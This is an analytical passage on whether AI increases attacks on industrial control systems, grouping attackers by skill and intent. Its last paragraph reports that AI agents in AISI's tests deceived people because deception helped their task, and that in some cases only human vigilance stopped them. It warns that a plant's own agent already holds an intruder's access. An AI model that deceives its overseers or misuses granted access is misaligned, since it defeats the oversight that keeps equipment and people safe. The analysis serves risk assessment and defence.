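Each argument fits a different group of attackers. Some states had the skill for decades but seldom used it, so a lack of intent probably restrained them, and AI gives them little new reason to attack. Hacktivists had the intent, but one of their 11 attacks in Waterfall's register for 2025 only delayed two flights at Kelowna. Better tools could matter much more to them, although they would still face the same relief valves and repair crews as everyone else. Criminals are in between, because AI may help them stop more factories for ransom but doesn't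 give them any interest in causing blackouts.

The Monterrey case is only weak evidence for a large effect, because the attempt on the controls failed. Clearer evidence would be a rise in the share of unskilled groups' intrusions that stop equipment at plants whose controllers are not open to the internet. Incident registers cannot yet show such a rise, because most public reports omit how the attack stopped operations.

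The rarity of hostile intent and expertise does not protect a plant from its own agent. The agents in AISI's tests deceived people because deception seemed to help with the task, and AISI wrote that in several cases only human vigilance kept them from succeeding. An agent with permission to run pumps already has the access and much of the knowledge that an intruder would have to acquire. Fear of retaliation, which restrains states, does not restrain an agent. The plant is protected only by whatever limits the owner has built into the agent's permissions and the equipment.
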